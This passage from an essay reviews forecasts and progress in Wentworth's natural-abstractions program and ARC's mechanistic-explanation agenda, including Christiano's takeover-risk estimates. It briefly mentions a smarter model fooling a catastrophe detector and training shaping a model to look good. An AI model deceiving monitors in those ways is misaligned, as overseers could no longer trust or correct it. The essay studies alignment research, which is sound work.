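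At the same time, he thought the excitement about "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 was probably overblown. If it was, he expected that advanced AI was perhaps ten years away and that a slump in AI was likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he thought AI might be able to improve itself within two to three years (by late 2026 to late 2027). No slump came, which by his own reasoning is evidence for the shorter timeline.

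In 2021 he said he would change strategy only once he saw no more than 18 to 24 months remaining. On the shorter timeline, that point has passed. The 2025 update gives no new odds or dates, and he and Lorell mostly plan to keep working on foundations "until very late in the game". They expect to hand some work to AI but think human understanding would still be the main limit, partly because people have to tell real progress from plausible nonsense.

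Wentworth's goals have changed more than his daily work. In 2021 he wanted an AI to learn human values and pursue them. By late 2022 he was open to other targets, such as corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI accepts correction, and he wanted to find out which targets an AI's own concepts could express. When he asked himself how this had affected his research, he answered, "It hasn't." The 2023 version of *The Plan* explains that he works on problems that block many plans at once, above all abstraction, rather than trying to make one particular plan succeed.

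This is a sensible way to choose problems when nobody knows which plan will work. It also makes the research harder to judge, because abandoning a plan doesn't necessarily count against the work done for it. By the end of 2025, Wentworth reported that the plan had not changed much, although he no longer had the optimism about the field on which he had originally based it.

### Christiano's return

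Christiano left ARC in 2024 to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In summer 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, and Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. He still works one day a week at the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that for the next six months he would focus mainly on ARC's search for mechanistic explanations and their use in detecting and correcting misalignment. He regards this as a backup plan. He guesses that existing alignment methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he doubts that people could invent a replacement during the resulting crisis.

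ARC's plan depends on two claims. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself, and he gives that less than even odds.

His estimate of about 10% is the chance that ARC will do all three of these things before AI makes its researchers obsolete: find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, extend the method to networks trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. Allowing for smaller benefits too, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

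This 10% and the 50% he gave in 2021 are estimates of different things. In 2021 he was estimating the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at all, while the new figure is the chance that ARC reaches a demanding set of goals in time. The lower number alone doesn't mean he has lost confidence.

Christiano also wrote that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability it will find out within 6 to 12 months. That period runs until mid-2027, so it is too early to check this forecast against the published work. He planned to explain his optimism in further posts, but none had appeared on ARC's blog by November.

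### How many people did this work?

Both programs are small. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online directory of research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 people work full-time on ARC's approach. The entry on *Natural abstractions* gives the same range for that field, including people outside Wentworth's program, such as Eisenstat. If staffing had stayed within this range for five years, each approach would have used between 5 and 50 person-years, which is modest even at the upper end for an attempt to found a new theory.

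Wentworth spent much of 2022 attending conferences and training new researchers, which took time away from his research. He later said that accepting nearly every invitation in the first half of the year was a mistake.

ARC's publications also understate how much it did. Matolcsi wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that he volunteered to explain ARC's plans to the public soon after he joined. He kept postponing it because he couldn't describe the plans to Christiano and Xu's satisfaction, and he thought this difficulty was a big part of why ARC had published so little about its agenda. His account partly excuses ARC for publishing so little, but it also suggests that the full plan was hard to convey even to a colleague.

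The researchers knew how small their teams were when they made the forecasts, so team size can explain slow progress but not the missed deadlines. ARC may now progress faster. Christiano expected it to grow rapidly within a few months, and it was recruiting researchers, a chief of staff and someone to automate its research with AI.

### Retreat or progress?

ARC moved from seeking honest answers about the diamond to detecting unusual causes, and then to estimating a network's average output. This could be seen as a retreat to easier problems or as the normal way to turn a vague problem into a solvable one.

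Neyman's explanation of the new goal partly supports the critic. It assumes that developers have a "catastrophe detector" and focuses on catastrophes too rare to measure by sampling. A smarter model could fool the detector, which is the same problem as the diamond and the camera, but Neyman treated that possibility as mostly out of scope.

Winer's 2026 account of what ARC has neglected supports the same conclusion. ARC had set anomaly detection aside and had spent very little time on real-world data or, recently, on what to align a model to. Winer expected it to be years before ARC could test solutions to the last of these problems. The parts of the plan closest to ontology identification have therefore received the least recent attention.

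Christiano anticipated the criticism in 2022, when he asked whether ARC was playing a "shell game" by moving the hard part of alignment into the step of finding explanations. His main answer was that researchers have traditionally struggled even to define what they want from an AI. He argued that a formal definition of an explanation would make finding one a well-posed search problem, which would be progress even if the search proved impossible. The argument is reasonable, but ARC has gained only part of the benefit because it still has no general definition of an explanation.

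The defender can also point out that ARC has made some of its claims more demanding. Under its stricter 2026 position, ARC can no longer blame a failure in a purely computational system on brute facts, meaning facts that have no explanation. A group that only wanted easier problems would have little reason to give up that excuse.

Winer wrote that one neglected part, real-world data, had also recently gone from something ARC didn't know how to approach to "a series of bounded technical questions". The idea is to learn about the data from samples but analyse the model mechanistically. For example, nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so ARC would measure it. Relying on samples of the data is safer than relying on samples of the model's behaviour, because training may have shaped the model to look good, while the data hasn't been shaped to mislead anyone.

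In a simple case, a network's inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown mean. Researchers can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output from that estimate. This gives a smaller error than running the same samples through the network and averaging the results.

A new question is useful if answering it helps answer the old one. By that test, ARC has made progress on explanation, because it can now prove results and enter contests it can lose, where it once had only an informal hope. It has postponed the problem of human concepts and has not noticeably reduced it.

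The charge of retreat applies less to Wentworth, because he has kept nearly the same question since 2021 and his translation theorem is directly about ontology identification. The stronger complaint, made by a reader of the 2025 update, is that he did not seem to be making much progress relative to how close he had said he was. His missed dates support that complaint, especially those for the practical tools that were supposed to test the theory.
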